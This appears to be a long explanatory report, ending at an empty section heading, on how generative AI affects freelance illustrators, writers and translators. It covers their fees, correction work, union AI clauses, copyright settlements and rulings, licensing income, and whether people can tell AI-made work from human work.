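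A client can negotiate a lower fee by citing AI, even without having tried it. Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi online freelancers for *Using the Tool That Replaces You*. One, who works in search optimisation and social media marketing, described asking clients why they had offered less and being told, "I can do this with AI, too." In the example, the fee should be £600 if AI is worth only £100 to the publisher, but a publisher who persuades the illustrator that it is worth £400 pays £450. She could refuse, since the publisher would lose a lot by walking away, but refusing is risky if she has rent due.

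Clients can also misjudge what AI is worth. A publisher who wrongly values it at £800 won't hire her at all, although both would have gained from a deal.

### What illustrators report

The Association of Illustrators, a UK professional body, surveyed 549 illustrators in 2026. The Bookseller's *Rise in number of illustrators losing work to GenAI, survey finds* (2026) quotes its conclusion that AI is changing "how commissions are structured, valued and carried out". The main figures appear in 新京报's *AI冲击插画行业，英国近半数受访者曾因此失去工作机会* (2026), an article in a Beijing newspaper:

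| Experience | Share of illustrators |
|---|---|
| Lost work because a client chose AI | 46% (32% in 2025) |
| Received AI images in a brief or mood board | 62% |
| Had a request to copy, alter or redraw an AI image | 36% |
| Faced pressure to accept lower fees | 31% |
| Had a request for a shorter deadline | 27% |

Among illustrators who knew they had lost work to AI and could estimate how much, over half put the loss at £2,500 or more in the past year, and almost a quarter put it at £10,000 or more.

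The rise from 32% to 46% doesn't prove that losses are speeding up. The question seems to cover work lost at any time, so an illustrator who lost one job in 2024 would still answer yes in 2026. The total also depends on who responded. Among illustrators who considered themselves part of a marginalised group, 60% had lost work to AI, compared with 36% of the others. A total of 46% implies that about 42% of respondents were in the first group. If that share had been smaller, the total would have been lower, even with the same rate of lost work in each group.

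People with a grievance also had more reason to take part. The invitation, the Association of Illustrators' *AI and the Future of Illustration*, asked recipients to share an open link and said the results would support campaigning. It mentioned reduced fees, shorter deadlines and AI images in briefs, although it also welcomed illustrators whom AI had not affected. The percentages are therefore probably too high for UK illustrators as a whole, but they are good evidence that all five experiences are common.

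Over half of respondents said their income from illustration had fallen in the past year, but the association cautions against blaming AI for all of the decline, because the economy is weak and clients have been squeezing creative budgets for years.

In this model, illustrators would struggle to tell whether a fee fell because of AI or because of a smaller marketing budget. If a smaller budget cuts the cover's value to the publisher from £1,000 to £800, the fee falls by £100. It also falls by £100 if the budget stays the same and the AI alternative becomes worth £200. In both cases, the illustrator sees only the lower offer and any reason the publisher gives.

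### Paid to correct

Requests to redraw AI images are part of a wider shift from making work to correcting it. *Quase metade dos ilustradores britânicos, incluindo quadrinistas, já perdeu trabalho* (Corrêa de Brito, 2026) reports that comic artists have lost jobs to AI, but that clients have also hired them to redraw or refine its images. A graphic designer told Hasan that many clients now send an AI-generated idea as the brief, and she then has to redo it.

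A client who already has a usable AI image is buying only an improvement. If the AI cover is worth £400 as it stands and would be worth £1,000 once corrected, the illustrator adds £600 of value, however long she takes. If she has to repaint nearly all of it, her minimum is still £300, but a fee halfway between that minimum and the value she adds is £450, instead of the £650 it would be if the client had no usable image.

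Clients may also misjudge how long the work will take. A publisher who assumes the repair will take five hours instead of ten might think her minimum is £150 and offer £375. If she accepts and the job takes ten hours, she earns £37.50 an hour, compared with £65 an hour for an original cover when there was no AI alternative.

Post-editing, in which a translator corrects a machine's draft instead of starting from the original text, can pay much less than translation. In FT中文网's *How AI has de-skilled translation*, a translator of TV subtitles from English to Czech said that one big agency paid $5 per minute of video before it switched to post-editing and $1.50 afterwards. At those rates, pay for a 40-minute episode would fall from $200 to $60. If the episode used to take ten hours, the translator would have to correct it in three to earn the same hourly rate. These rates come from one person's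 account of one agency.

*From Producing to Validating* (Rajpal, 2026) argues that repairing fluent but inaccurate text can take more care than translating from scratch. A translator can easily spot a clumsy sentence but has to check a smooth one against the original to see that its meaning is wrong. Rajpal also thinks clients see correction as work almost anyone can do. If the clients are right, more people compete for it, and each has less power to ask for a share of the gain.

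People also seem to pay less for work that looks easy. *The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants consistently set lower pay for workers who used AI, across 13 studies with 4,956 participants. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how good participants thought the work was, and it also appeared when participants paid real gig workers.

Participants paid workers who used AI less because they believed those workers had put in less effort and made less of the core creative contribution. Both beliefs are likely to lower the pay of someone who corrects a client's AI image. Workers who used AI but kept creative control of the central tasks recovered most of the lost pay, but that control is hard to keep when the client has already chosen the composition. However, people deciding pay in an experiment have no deadline to meet or favourite illustrator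 to keep, so these studies are better evidence of attitudes to AI use than of the discount in real commissions.

Correction can also pay well. A web developer told Hasan that clients often build 60% to 70% of a software project with AI and then get stuck, and that finishing it takes a fairly senior developer. An app that doesn't work may be worth nothing to the client, in which case A is zero even though most of the code exists. With the numbers from the cover example, if a draft is useless on its own but halves the worker's time, the fee would be £575 for five hours, or £115 an hour. The price of a repair depends heavily on whether the client could use the draft as it is, and on how many people can do the job.

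### Does correction wear down skills?

Rajpal's larger claim is that correcting AI drafts leads to deskilling, the loss of skills that a worker no longer practises. Freelancers learn mainly through paid jobs, since no employer trains them. A writer who spends her days removing errors from AI drafts gets less practice at writing. If AI later needs less correction, she loses that work too and is left with weaker skills than when she started.

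The argument is plausible, but Rajpal did not measure anyone's skills. The article is a position paper, which sets out a view for debate. It draws on earlier research into translation and programming and on interviews from an unfinished study, but Rajpal does not report how many people took part in the interviews.

*Upskilling with Generative AI* (Imteyaz, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 71 freelancers and interviewed 20 of them. Only 16 of the 71 worked mainly in writing and content, and five in design. The freelancers increasingly learned whatever would keep them employable in the short term, and they spent time checking whether what AI taught them was right. They picked up real skills from AI but had trouble proving them to clients. So AI may teach some skills while correction work erodes others, but skills that clients can't see do little to raise fees.

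A better test would follow two similar groups of writers for a year or more, one mostly drafting and the other mostly correcting AI text. Judges who didn't know each writer's group could then rate work the writers had done without AI.

### Why freelancers adopt AI even if it lowers prices

AI can make an illustrator better off while reducing her fee. Suppose it cuts the time for a cover from ten hours to five, and she won't work for less than £30 an hour. Her minimum falls from £300 to £150. The publisher's own AI alternative is worth £400 throughout:

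| | Hours | Minimum (r) | Worker's share (b) | Fee | Pay per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No illustrator uses AI | 10 | £300 | 0.5 | £450 | £45 |
| Only she uses AI | 5 | £150 | 0.5 | £375 | £75 |
| All illustrators use AI and undercut one another | 5 | £150 | 0 | £150 | £30 |

If she is the only one using AI, she can paint two covers in ten hours and earn £750 instead of £450, provided she can find a second commission. If the publisher doesn't know that she works faster, she may keep the old fee of £450 for each cover.

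Once her rivals have the same tools, they can bid the fee down to £150, and the publisher gets the whole benefit. An illustrator who refuses to use AI still needs £300 for her ten hours, so she loses the job. Each illustrator therefore has a reason to adopt AI, even though they would all earn more per hour if nobody did. This is an extreme case. If cheaper covers led publishers to order many more, illustrators would be busier and have less reason to undercut one another.

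Hasan calls a similar pattern the "adoption bind". Of the 30 freelancers, 21 used generative AI in their work, 16 said it was replacing freelance work, and 13 were in both groups. Eleven of the 16 expected it to replace somebody else, such as beginners or people in other fields. One former graphic designer said freelancers had an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than $5, but that people now charge $1 to $3. The designer blamed inexperienced newcomers first, and then AI and template sites such as Canva.

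An informal rule like this collapses easily because nobody can enforce it, unlike a collective agreement between a union and employers.

Hasan's interviews can show how prices might fall, but not how often this happens. Only three of the 30 interviewees described price pressure directly, and none said that their own use of AI had lowered their prices. Even if the 30 had been a random sample, the share of all Bangladeshi freelancers facing price pressure could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. But Hasan recruited them through personal contacts, referrals and Facebook groups, and 25 were students. More than three of the interviewees may also have faced price pressure, since the questions were about AI's effects in general and some people may not have thought to mention prices.

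Larger surveys support the idea that many creative workers use AI without benefiting much. In Envato's survey of 1,033 creative workers in 103 countries, 58% used AI every day, up from 49% a year earlier, but only one in four reported any financial benefit (May, 2026, *Creatives use AI daily, but few are earning more from it*). Envato sells AI tools and sponsored the article, so it had little reason to play down the gains. Over half of the AI users had used it on important client work without telling the client, possibly because some feared a lower fee.

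In a separate survey of 882 creative professionals, reported in May's *The state of the creative industry 2026*, 86% used AI but only 10% thought its overall effect on their industry was positive. May concludes that they adopt it because they feel they have to, but people can also find a tool useful while disliking what it does to their trade.

Pressure to use AI can come from employers as well as from prices. In the survey by Jiang and colleagues, visual artists whose superiors encouraged them to use AI tended to have formal jobs, and one said the encouragement felt mandatory. Artists whose clients or superiors discouraged it were mostly freelancers or worked directly with clients. A freelancer may therefore not be told to use AI but still struggle to match the fees and deadlines of people who use it. A third of the artists said that clients or employers now expected work sooner.

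### When does competition pass the gains to clients?

Workers keep more of the gain from AI when few rivals can offer the same thing. Consistent with this, *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) found that greater exposure to AI was associated with higher wages in parts of the labour market with little competition, while crowding pushed wages down. The study covers workers in general, so it is only indirect evidence about freelance illustrators or writers.

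AI can also make competition fiercer by hiding differences between workers. On one freelance platform, employers used to favour applicants who tailored their applications to the job. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) found that tailoring stopped being a useful sign of effort once AI could do it in seconds. Employers then relied more on price, which favoured workers who charged less and were, on average, less able. The study estimates that workers lose while employers are barely affected, because the lower pay makes up for the lower ability. A good copywriter may therefore earn less even if AI can't match her writing, because she can no longer use a tailored application to show her ability before she is hired.

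### Clients who want a person

For some clients, the AI alternative is worth nothing. Jiang and colleagues found that about a third of artists had clients or superiors who discouraged AI, often because of worries about copyright, quality or reputation. One illustrator said publishers strongly enforced rules against it but advertisers were less strict. If using AI would embarrass a publisher, the fee in the cover example stays at £650, however good AI images become. If readers also value a hand-painted cover enough to make it worth £1,200 to the publisher, the fee rises to £750.

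Some artists report such gains. One illustrator and printer in the survey said that the spread of AI images had brought in more customers. *The Market for Imperfection*, a commentary based on conversations with illustrators and agents at the end of 2025, describes some illustrators who thrived that year as clients looked for visibly human work. But it doesn't establish how many did, and the conversations were unlikely to include people who had already left the trade.

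Clients may also come back after finding that AI was worth less than they had thought. If the publisher's estimate of A drops from £400 to £100, the illustrator's fee rises from £450 to £600. Rajpal's interviews suggest a less welcome outcome, in which clients notice the faults in AI text but keep using it and hire freelancers to fix it.

Some people pay artists to remake AI images they already like, according to TechRadar's *People are now paying real artists to recreate AI-generated art*. These customers want a person to make the image, so better AI images don't remove their reason to hire an artist. This could become a useful source of commissions, but there is little sign so far that such demand has strengthened artists' position overall. In Jiang and colleagues' survey, 57% of respondents said AI had reduced individual artists' bargaining power, while 6% said it had increased it.

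## What have unions, lawsuits and licences won?

Unions have won the firmest protection against AI, but only for people who work under their contracts, mostly in film, television and advertising. One lawsuit won authors about $3,100 per eligible book, as compensation for piracy, not for lost work. Most licence money goes to companies that own large catalogues. Freelance copywriters and illustrators, who seem to have lost a lot of work to AI, have gained very little from unions, lawsuits or licences.

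### Screenwriters

The Writers Guild of America (WGA), which represents American film and television writers, negotiates one contract with the major studios and streaming services. In 2023 its members went on strike for nearly five months, partly over AI. Under the contract that ended the strike, AI does not count as a writer, and a studio must tell a writer if it gives her AI-generated material, according to WGA (2023). She may use AI herself if the studio agrees, but the studio can't require her to.

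The most valuable clause in the WGA contract protects a screenwriter's pay. Without it, a studio could generate a bad screenplay, hand it to a writer and pay her the smaller fee for a rewrite. The studio must instead treat her as the first writer, according to WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*. The AI script also can't reduce her credit or take away her "separated rights", which the writer of an original script keeps. The clause prevents the kind of discount that clients can demand from an illustrator when they already have a usable AI image.

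The clause covers only AI material that nobody has published or exploited before. A studio that adapted an AI-written novel already sold on Amazon could perhaps count the novel as source material and pay the screenwriter less.

The contract protects the price of a script but doesn't require studios to order any. The guild says in its own summary of its 2026 contract that the industry's contraction has reduced the number of jobs (WGA). A studio that uses AI to develop ideas and then hires four writers instead of eight can still follow every rule about pay and credit.

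The 2026 contract runs until May 2030. It keeps the 2023 terms and adds one about training. If a studio licenses guild members' scripts for AI training, it must notify the guild in writing and, if asked, meet to discuss the licence, "including remuneration, if any" (WGA). The clause doesn't entitle writers to a share of the money. It applies only when the studio is paid, the buyer is an unaffiliated company, and the AI system is commercially available to the public, so it doesn't cover a studio that trains a private model on its own scripts.

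AI was a secondary concern for the guild in 2026, when it put much of its bargaining effort into its health fund. The fund expects at least $321 million in extra contributions over the four years.

### Actors and their digital copies

SAG-AFTRA, the union for American screen actors, has to deal with two kinds of AI performance: digital replicas, which copy a real performer's face or voice, and synthetic performers, which look human but aren't recognisable as any real person. The best-known synthetic performer is Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress".

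The union's members approved a new four-year contract with the studios in June 2026. Dalton (2026), in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, reports that more than 90% of the votes were in favour, on a turnout of about 19%. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out the changes for replicas, including these:

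| Situation | Earlier contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
| A studio builds a replica from film footage, without scanning the actor | Not explicitly covered | Same protections as for a scanned replica |
| A studio uses a replica it did not create, such as one the actor supplies | Consent required, but no minimum fee | At least the minimum day rate, plus residuals (payments for reuse) where a live performance would earn them |
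| A studio uses a replica to dub the actor into another language | No consent required | Consent required for productions that start filming from July 2027 |

The dubbing rule helps the actor on screen more than the dubbing artists who might lose their jobs. If an American star agrees to have software dub her into French in her own voice, the French actress who usually dubs her has no say under this contract, though she may benefit if the star refuses.

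The union had less success with synthetic performers. Before the talks, observers expected it to propose a "Tilly Tax", which would have required producers who used a synthetic performer to pay a fund as much as a union actor would have earned in the role. Two studio sources told TheWrap (*SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*) that the studios would not consider the tax because they had not yet used synthetic performers.

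Instead, the studios agreed that they don't intend to use a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value". The synthetic performer has to offer something that a digital replica of a real actor could not. This matters because a replica requires the actor's consent and payment. Producers must also notify the union and bargain with it before using a synthetic performer. If they break these rules, an arbitrator can award more than the role would have paid.

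Nobody has defined "significant additional value", so the strength of this protection depends on how producers expect arbitrators to rule. Suppose a producer would save $10,000 by using a synthetic performer but owe $40,000 if she lost. She might risk it if she had a one-in-five chance of losing, since the expected penalty would be $8,000, but probably not if the chance were even and the expected penalty $20,000. The Tilly Tax would have removed the saving on the actor's fee in every case. However, the union's chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, told TheWrap that bargaining and arbitration would take about a month, which can be expensive when a crew is waiting.

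SAG-AFTRA's 2025 commercials contracts require an advertiser that uses an actor's digital replica to generate a performance to pay 1.5 times the normal session fee, plus the usual fees for holding and using the advert (*Member Message Important Commercials Contracts Voting Information*). Using the replica therefore costs more in fees than booking the actor. The rule also covers voices, but it doesn't help someone who records cheap online adverts for clients outside the union's contracts.

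### Why most freelancers have no such contract

Screenwriters can bargain together because US law treats them as employees. The studio hires them and normally owns the copyright in their scripts, but they have a union contract. Novelists usually keep their copyright and license it to a publisher, as do most freelance illustrators, so the law treats them as independent businesses and they have to negotiate alone or through an agent.

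US labour law protects collective bargaining by employees but not by independent contractors, and competition law generally forbids independent businesses from agreeing on prices. If 500 illustrators promised one another not to paint a book cover for less than $500, a court could treat that as price-fixing. A professional body can publish fee surveys and advise a member on a quote, but it has to be careful about telling all its members what to charge. The unwritten $5 minimum for logos that one Bangladeshi designer described would be hard to turn into a formal rule in many countries, even if somebody could enforce it.

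The line between workers and businesses is not fixed. In 2022 a US appeals court ruled that jockeys in Puerto Rico could act together over pay even though they were independent contractors, because they were selling their labour. An illustrator could argue that a commission fee is also payment for labour, but the argument is weaker when she sells a licence for a picture she has already painted.

The European Commission's 2022 guidelines allow self-employed people without staff to bargain together if they are in a similar position to employees, for example because they earn at least half their income from one client. The Commission also said it would not act against collective agreements with clients that have at least ten staff or more than €2 million in turnover. Many publishers are well above those thresholds. The guidelines don't apply in the UK or the US.

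Workers need leverage as well as permission to bargain. The WGA negotiates with a few large companies that act together, and a strike can shut down their productions. A copywriter on Upwork has many small, unconnected clients, and if she refuses a job, thousands of people in other countries can take it. An agreement between European illustrators and large publishers seems achievable, but one covering everyone who buys product descriptions does not.

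### What Anthropic paid for

Authors can also act together through copyright class actions, in which US courts allow a few people to sue on behalf of a large group. In 2024 three authors sued Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training Claude on books was fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission. But he found that Anthropic had violated authors' rights by keeping more than 7 million pirated books in a "central library", according to Reuters' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 bil. settlement of copyright lawsuit* (2026).

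Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion in the largest known US copyright settlement, and another judge gave final approval in July 2026. The company must also destroy the files it downloaded from two pirate libraries. In return, authors gave up claims about Anthropic's acquisition and copying of the listed books up to 25 August 2025. They kept the right to sue over anything Claude writes and over future conduct, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026).

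Anthropic's $1.5 billion payment is best understood as the price of building a pirate library. It doesn't establish a price for training, and nobody had to prove that Claude had reduced any author's sales. According to the Authors Guild, Anthropic has told the court that neither pirated collection was in the training data of any model it released commercially. News reports often get the payment's purpose wrong. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026), for example, describes it as a price for the pirated text used to train Claude.

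Many authors got nothing because their books did not qualify. A book needed a standard identification number and a US copyright registration made within five years of publication and before Anthropic downloaded the book, according to Writer Beware's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*. Those rules excluded many foreign and self-published authors who had never registered. Authors and publishers claimed 440,490 of the 482,460 works on the final list, or 91.3% (Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026)).

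The court cut the lawyers' fees to about $101.56 million, which left more for the claimants. Ignoring interest and smaller costs, each claimed work should receive:

($1,500 million − $101.56 million) ÷ 440,490 ≈ $3,175

The first instalment, due in the week of 23 November 2026, was $2,203.56 per work (Faisal), or about 70% of the award (Anthropic Copyright Settlement), which implies a total of about $3,150 per work. Anthropic had until September 2027, the second anniversary of the preliminary approval, to pay the last $450 million, but its stock market flotation made the money due within 30 days, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026).

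Self-published authors keep the whole amount. For most traditionally published books, the default is an equal split with the publisher, so the author gets about $1,575. Educational books have no default split and follow the publishing contract. PayAuthors' *Textbook and Academic Authors Association tells the Bartz judge the settlement's claim-dispute* (2026) reports that a textbook authors' association has complained to the judge that the process for settling disputes is confusing and favours publishers.

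US law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work for this kind of infringement, or about $362 million to $72 billion for all 482,460 works. The amount depends partly on whether the infringement was deliberate. The settlement is four times the minimum and about 2% of the maximum. Some authors objected that it was too small, but the judge replied that they had not realistically weighed the risks of a trial, which could have left them with nothing. Others opted out and sued separately. They and Anthropic have agreed to mediate by 14 June 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Joint filing* (2026).

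### Why Meta won

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court took a very different view of the harm to authors in a similar case. Thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and Sarah Silverman, had sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. US judges weigh four factors to decide whether copying is fair use, and Chhabria considered the effect on the market for the original work the most important.

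Chhabria examined three ways in which Meta might have harmed that market. The first was that Llama might reproduce the books, but the authors' own expert could not get it to produce more than 50 words from any of them. The second was that the authors had lost licence fees for training. He rejected this as circular, because authors lose a fee only if the law already entitles them to one.

The third was market dilution. Chhabria thought large numbers of competing books written with AI could often be enough to defeat a fair use defence. He expected less harm to a famous novelist, whose readers want her books in particular, than to an unknown romance writer, who is easier to replace.

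Meta still won, because the authors had barely raised dilution and offered no evidence of it. Meta had submitted a statistical analysis that found no effect of Llama on the authors' sales. Chhabria wrote that "these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments", and stressed that his decision did not make Meta's training lawful in general. The ruling bound only the 13 authors, because the case was not a class action.

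Authors could now bring better evidence, such as the fall in launch revenue among self-published novels, but it would still be hard to use in court. Those figures cover novels made with any AI model, and a plaintiff would probably have to connect the harm to one company's copying. If Llama could have written the same romances after training only on books out of copyright, then copying the plaintiff's novel did not cause the increase in AI romances. The developer could also argue that most AI novels on Amazon came from its competitors' models.

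Alsup rejected the idea of dilution. He compared it to complaining that schools teach children to write well, since this also produces competing books. Chhabria thought the comparison was poor, because a teacher can't help one person produce countless books in a fraction of the usual time. Copyright has traditionally protected authors from copying and not from competition, which favours Alsup. But courts applying the fair use test consider how copying affects the market, and a machine that makes substitutes cheaply could do more damage than a pirate edition.

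### Other cases

Neither decision binds other judges. In July 2026 an Anthropic lawyer told Reuters that training on books as fair use "remains the law today". That is true of Alsup's ruling, but the wider question is still open. In an earlier case, between the information company Thomson Reuters and the legal research firm Ross Intelligence, a judge found that training on copyrighted material was not fair use. Ross's tool was a search engine for lawyers and did not generate text, so the comparison with chatbots is imperfect.

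The most closely watched US case is the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. The WGA says that it, SAG-AFTRA and other unions filed briefs supporting the newspaper at the end of October 2026. The dilution argument may be stronger for news articles than for novels, because a chatbot's summary of this morning's report can replace a visit to the newspaper's website.

In the UK, the main case has done little for creators so far. The image library Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it could not show that the training took place in the UK. In November 2025 the High Court ruled that the finished model was not an "infringing copy" of Getty's photographs, since it did not store them. Getty won only a narrow trade mark claim, over generated images that showed its watermark,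 and later got permission to appeal on the infringing-copy question. Even if UK law forbids unlicensed training, the ruling leaves British photographers with a problem, because a developer can train its model in another country.

### Who gets the licence money?

AI companies have signed many licences since 2023, and these pay creators without a trial. How much each creator receives depends mostly on who owns the rights.

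Book authors have had some of the clearest licensing terms. In November 2024 HarperCollins offered some non-fiction authors $2,500 each to let an AI company train on a book for three years, with the publisher keeping another $2,500. Authors could refuse, a choice that some academic publishers didn't give theirs. Taylor & Francis's parent company signed a deal with Microsoft initially worth more than $10 million, and many authors learned of it from the news.

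News deals are larger, but reporters seldom receive a direct share. Amazon reportedly pays the *New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year. Salaried reporters may benefit indirectly if the money keeps their newsroom open, but freelancers who sold all rights to their articles have no claim to it. *Le Monde* in France, an exception, has agreed to give journalists a quarter of its income from such deals.

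A photographer's share of a licensing deal can be very small. In 2024 the head of Freepik, an image library, said it had licensed most of its 200 million images for two to four cents each. At three cents an image, the whole library would bring in $6 million, and a photographer with 2,000 pictures in it would account for $60 of that, before Freepik took its cut.

Record labels have used lawsuits to win licensing deals. In late 2025 Universal settled with the AI music company Udio, and Warner settled with both Udio and its rival Suno. The labels said artists could choose whether to take part in the new licensed services. They did not disclose how much the AI companies paid, so musicians can't easily tell whether they are getting a fair share.

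### A cheque and a year of lost commissions

Suppose a freelance writer in the US has published one book and also writes articles for companies at $300 each. AI costs her one article a month, or $3,600 a year. Here is how far each kind of payment would go:

| Payment for one book | Amount to the author | Months of lost articles it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic settlement, self-published | $3,150 | 10.5 |
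| Anthropic settlement, equal split with publisher | $1,575 | 5.3 |
| HarperCollins licence, three years | $2,500 | 8.3 |

None of the payments covers all of her first year's loss. If the lost work doesn't return, she will have lost $10,800 after three years, and the largest payment replaces 29% of that. If she earns $150 from other work in the hours each article used to take, her loss falls to $1,800 a year, and the self-published author's cheque covers 21 months of it.

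The payments also don't depend on who was harmed. A novelist with ten eligible self-published books would receive about $31,500 even if she had lost no readers to AI, while a copywriter who had lost half her clients but never published a book would receive nothing. The settlement and the licences pay for the use of past work, but most of the harm on freelance platforms is the loss of future work.

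### Who should pay, and for what?

AI developers have a serious case against paying for every work they train on. A person can read a thousand novels, learn how a thriller works and write one, owing the novelists only the price of the books. Developers argue that a model does much the same when it learns patterns from text, as long as it doesn't reproduce the originals. In the Kadrey case, Meta also argued that no single book had economic value as training data, because removing one would make no noticeable difference to the model. If developers had to negotiate with millions of rights holders, only the richest companies could be left able to build models, or training could move to countries with looser rules.

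Creators reply that comparing a model to one reader is misleading, because a model is a commercial product that can serve millions of customers at once. A single book may be worth almost nothing to a developer, but the same is true of a single song to a streaming service, and musicians still get paid. Companies wouldn't sign licences if the material as a whole had no value. Meta had looked into licensing books before it turned to pirate libraries. Creators also object that developers benefit from their work while the resulting products reduce demand for it.

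Developers are most persuasive when they argue against having to negotiate separately and pay a large fee for each work, and creators when they argue for some payment to them as a group, especially where AI competes with them. Neither argument settles how much is fair, because nobody knows what licences would cost if the law clearly required them. Today's prices reflect the chance that a court will decide developers can use the material for free.

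Collective licensing would avoid millions of separate negotiations. One organisation would sell access to a whole catalogue and share out the income, as royalty-collecting societies do when radio stations play music. British licensing bodies for authors and publishers began developing such a licence for AI training in 2025. Participation is voluntary, though, and a developer that believes it can legally train without a licence has little reason to buy one.

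A compulsory scheme would remove that problem. In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed giving AI developers an automatic right to train on lawfully accessed works in return for royalties. Creators would lose the right to refuse, which many would regard as their most important right. The payments might also be small. A 1% levy on $50 billion of annual AI revenue would raise $500 million a year, or $100 each if 5 million creators shared it equally.

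Any such scheme also needs a rule for dividing the money. Paying for each work according to how much it contributed to training would require records that developers rarely publish. The WGA supports bills in Congress and California that would make developers disclose more about the copyrighted works they use. Paying according to past sales would be simpler but would mostly reward authors who are already successful.

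The Tilly Tax charges for replacing a worker rather than for using past work, which is closer to the harm that freelancers report. It is practical when a studio has to fill a known role at a known minimum wage. It is much harder to apply when a small business generates its own "About us" page, because nobody can tell whether the business would otherwise have hired a writer.

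## Can people or detection software tell who made a work?

Most people cannot reliably tell AI-generated text, pictures or music from human work, though a few people who use AI heavily are very good at spotting AI-generated articles. The best AI detectors catch nearly all unedited AI text in English and rarely flag human text as AI-generated. But neither people nor software can establish how much a person contributed to an AI-assisted work, which is what many disputes are about.

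### Which writing do readers prefer?

Tests of which text readers prefer don't show whether they can tell who or what wrote it, because a reader can prefer an AI-written passage without suspecting that AI wrote it. Chakrabarty and Dhillon tested preference in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026). They recruited 28 writers, nearly all current or former students of US graduate programmes in creative writing, to imitate 50 acclaimed authors such as Margaret Atwood and Kazuo Ishiguro. For each task, a writer received 20 excerpts from the author's work, a description of the author's style and a summary of the scene. The writer had unlimited time to write 200 to 450 words and earned $75.

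The researchers gave three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) the same instructions. For 30 living authors, they also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on each author's complete works.

Judges then compared a human excerpt with an AI excerpt of the same scene. The researchers didn't tell them which was which, because knowing that AI wrote a text can bias readers. The judges were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 131 college-educated lay readers. Three writers and five lay readers judged each pair, and the majority in each group decided:

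| Pairs in which the majority preferred the AI excerpt | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Writing quality, according to writers | 17.3% | 62.2% |
| Writing quality, according to lay readers | 56.0% | 68.9% |
| Closeness to the author's style, according to writers | 28.0% | 81.1% |
| Closeness to the author's style, according to lay readers | 47.3% | 80.0% |

The lay readers' 56% could be chance, since it comes from only 150 pairs. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports clearer results from a companion experiment, in which 516 general readers chose prompted AI for its quality in 50% to 62% of comparisons, depending on the model.

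Lay readers tended to prefer clear writing, while the writers looked for a distinctive voice and precise images. One lay reader complained of "unbearably long" sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for long sentences. Lay readers also seldom agreed about which excerpt was better.

The comparison favoured the fine-tuned model in some ways, because it had trained on everything an author had published, while the human writers worked from 20 excerpts and had to suppress their own style. The 450-word excerpts were also too short to show whether AI can sustain a plot. But the models tested are old, and newer ones may need less help to please expert readers.

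Chakrabarty and Dhillon conclude that even trained writers cannot tell fine-tuned AI writing from human writing, but they never asked the writers who judged the excerpts to do so. Those writers chose the AI excerpt for style in 81% of pairs. They would have chosen it about half the time if they had seen no difference, so they must have noticed one, even if they did not attribute it to AI. Some were shocked when they learned the source, including one who felt "pretty horrified" and had expected to be better at recognising AI writing.

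### Can people name the source?

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked people whether a person or AI had written an article. They used non-fiction articles from US publications and an AI-written counterpart to each, with the same headline and a similar length. Four people who did not use AI for writing labelled 57% of the AI articles as AI, but also about 52% of the human ones, so they were practically guessing. Five people who often used AI for writing or editing correctly labelled 93% of the AI articles and mislabelled about 3% of the human ones.

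The majority vote of those five was wrong on only one of 300 articles. They knew which words AI overuses, such as "crucial" and "testament", and expected people to make more grammatical mistakes than AI does. The less experienced group treated any unusual word or neutral tone as a sign of AI. They were almost as confident as the experienced group, at 4.0 out of 5 compared with 4.4.

The experiment shows that some people have this skill, but not how common it is. After one heavy AI user did very well, the researchers looked for four more people with a similar background. Even within this group, one person wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in one round, and another caught only 17% of the articles by a more advanced model. Relying on one experienced editor is therefore much riskier for a publisher than asking five.

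Poetry seems to be harder. Dibia cites a study in which readers identified the source of poems correctly only 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. They also rated the AI poems higher for rhythm and beauty.

For images, the results depend heavily on which pictures the researchers choose. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026), participants saw one portrait at a time and judged whether it was a real photograph or AI-generated. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), which compares these participants with AI models, reports that they correctly identified 85.7% of the photographs and 84.7% of the AI portraits. They identified 88.9% of the images from Google's Imagen 3 and 80.4% of those from ChatGPT.

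Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, reports an average accuracy of only 54% among 165 people. Pavão chose difficult images, including hand-picked ones from the image generator Midjourney. This result may be closer to what a buyer faces, because anyone who passes off AI pictures as their own can also throw away those with obvious faults. Both experiments used realistic images, and people may do better or worse with paintings. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025) cites earlier research in which people recognised AI artwork in 56% of cases.

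Listeners also struggle to identify AI-generated music. *Echoes of Humanity* (2025) tested whether listeners could tell which song in a pair was AI-generated and which was by an independent musician. With randomly paired songs, they did no better than guessing, even though some could point to cues such as repetitive structure or artificial-sounding vocals. So the low listening figures for AI songs on Deezer and Apple Music probably don't mean that most people can hear the difference.

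### What do AI detectors measure?

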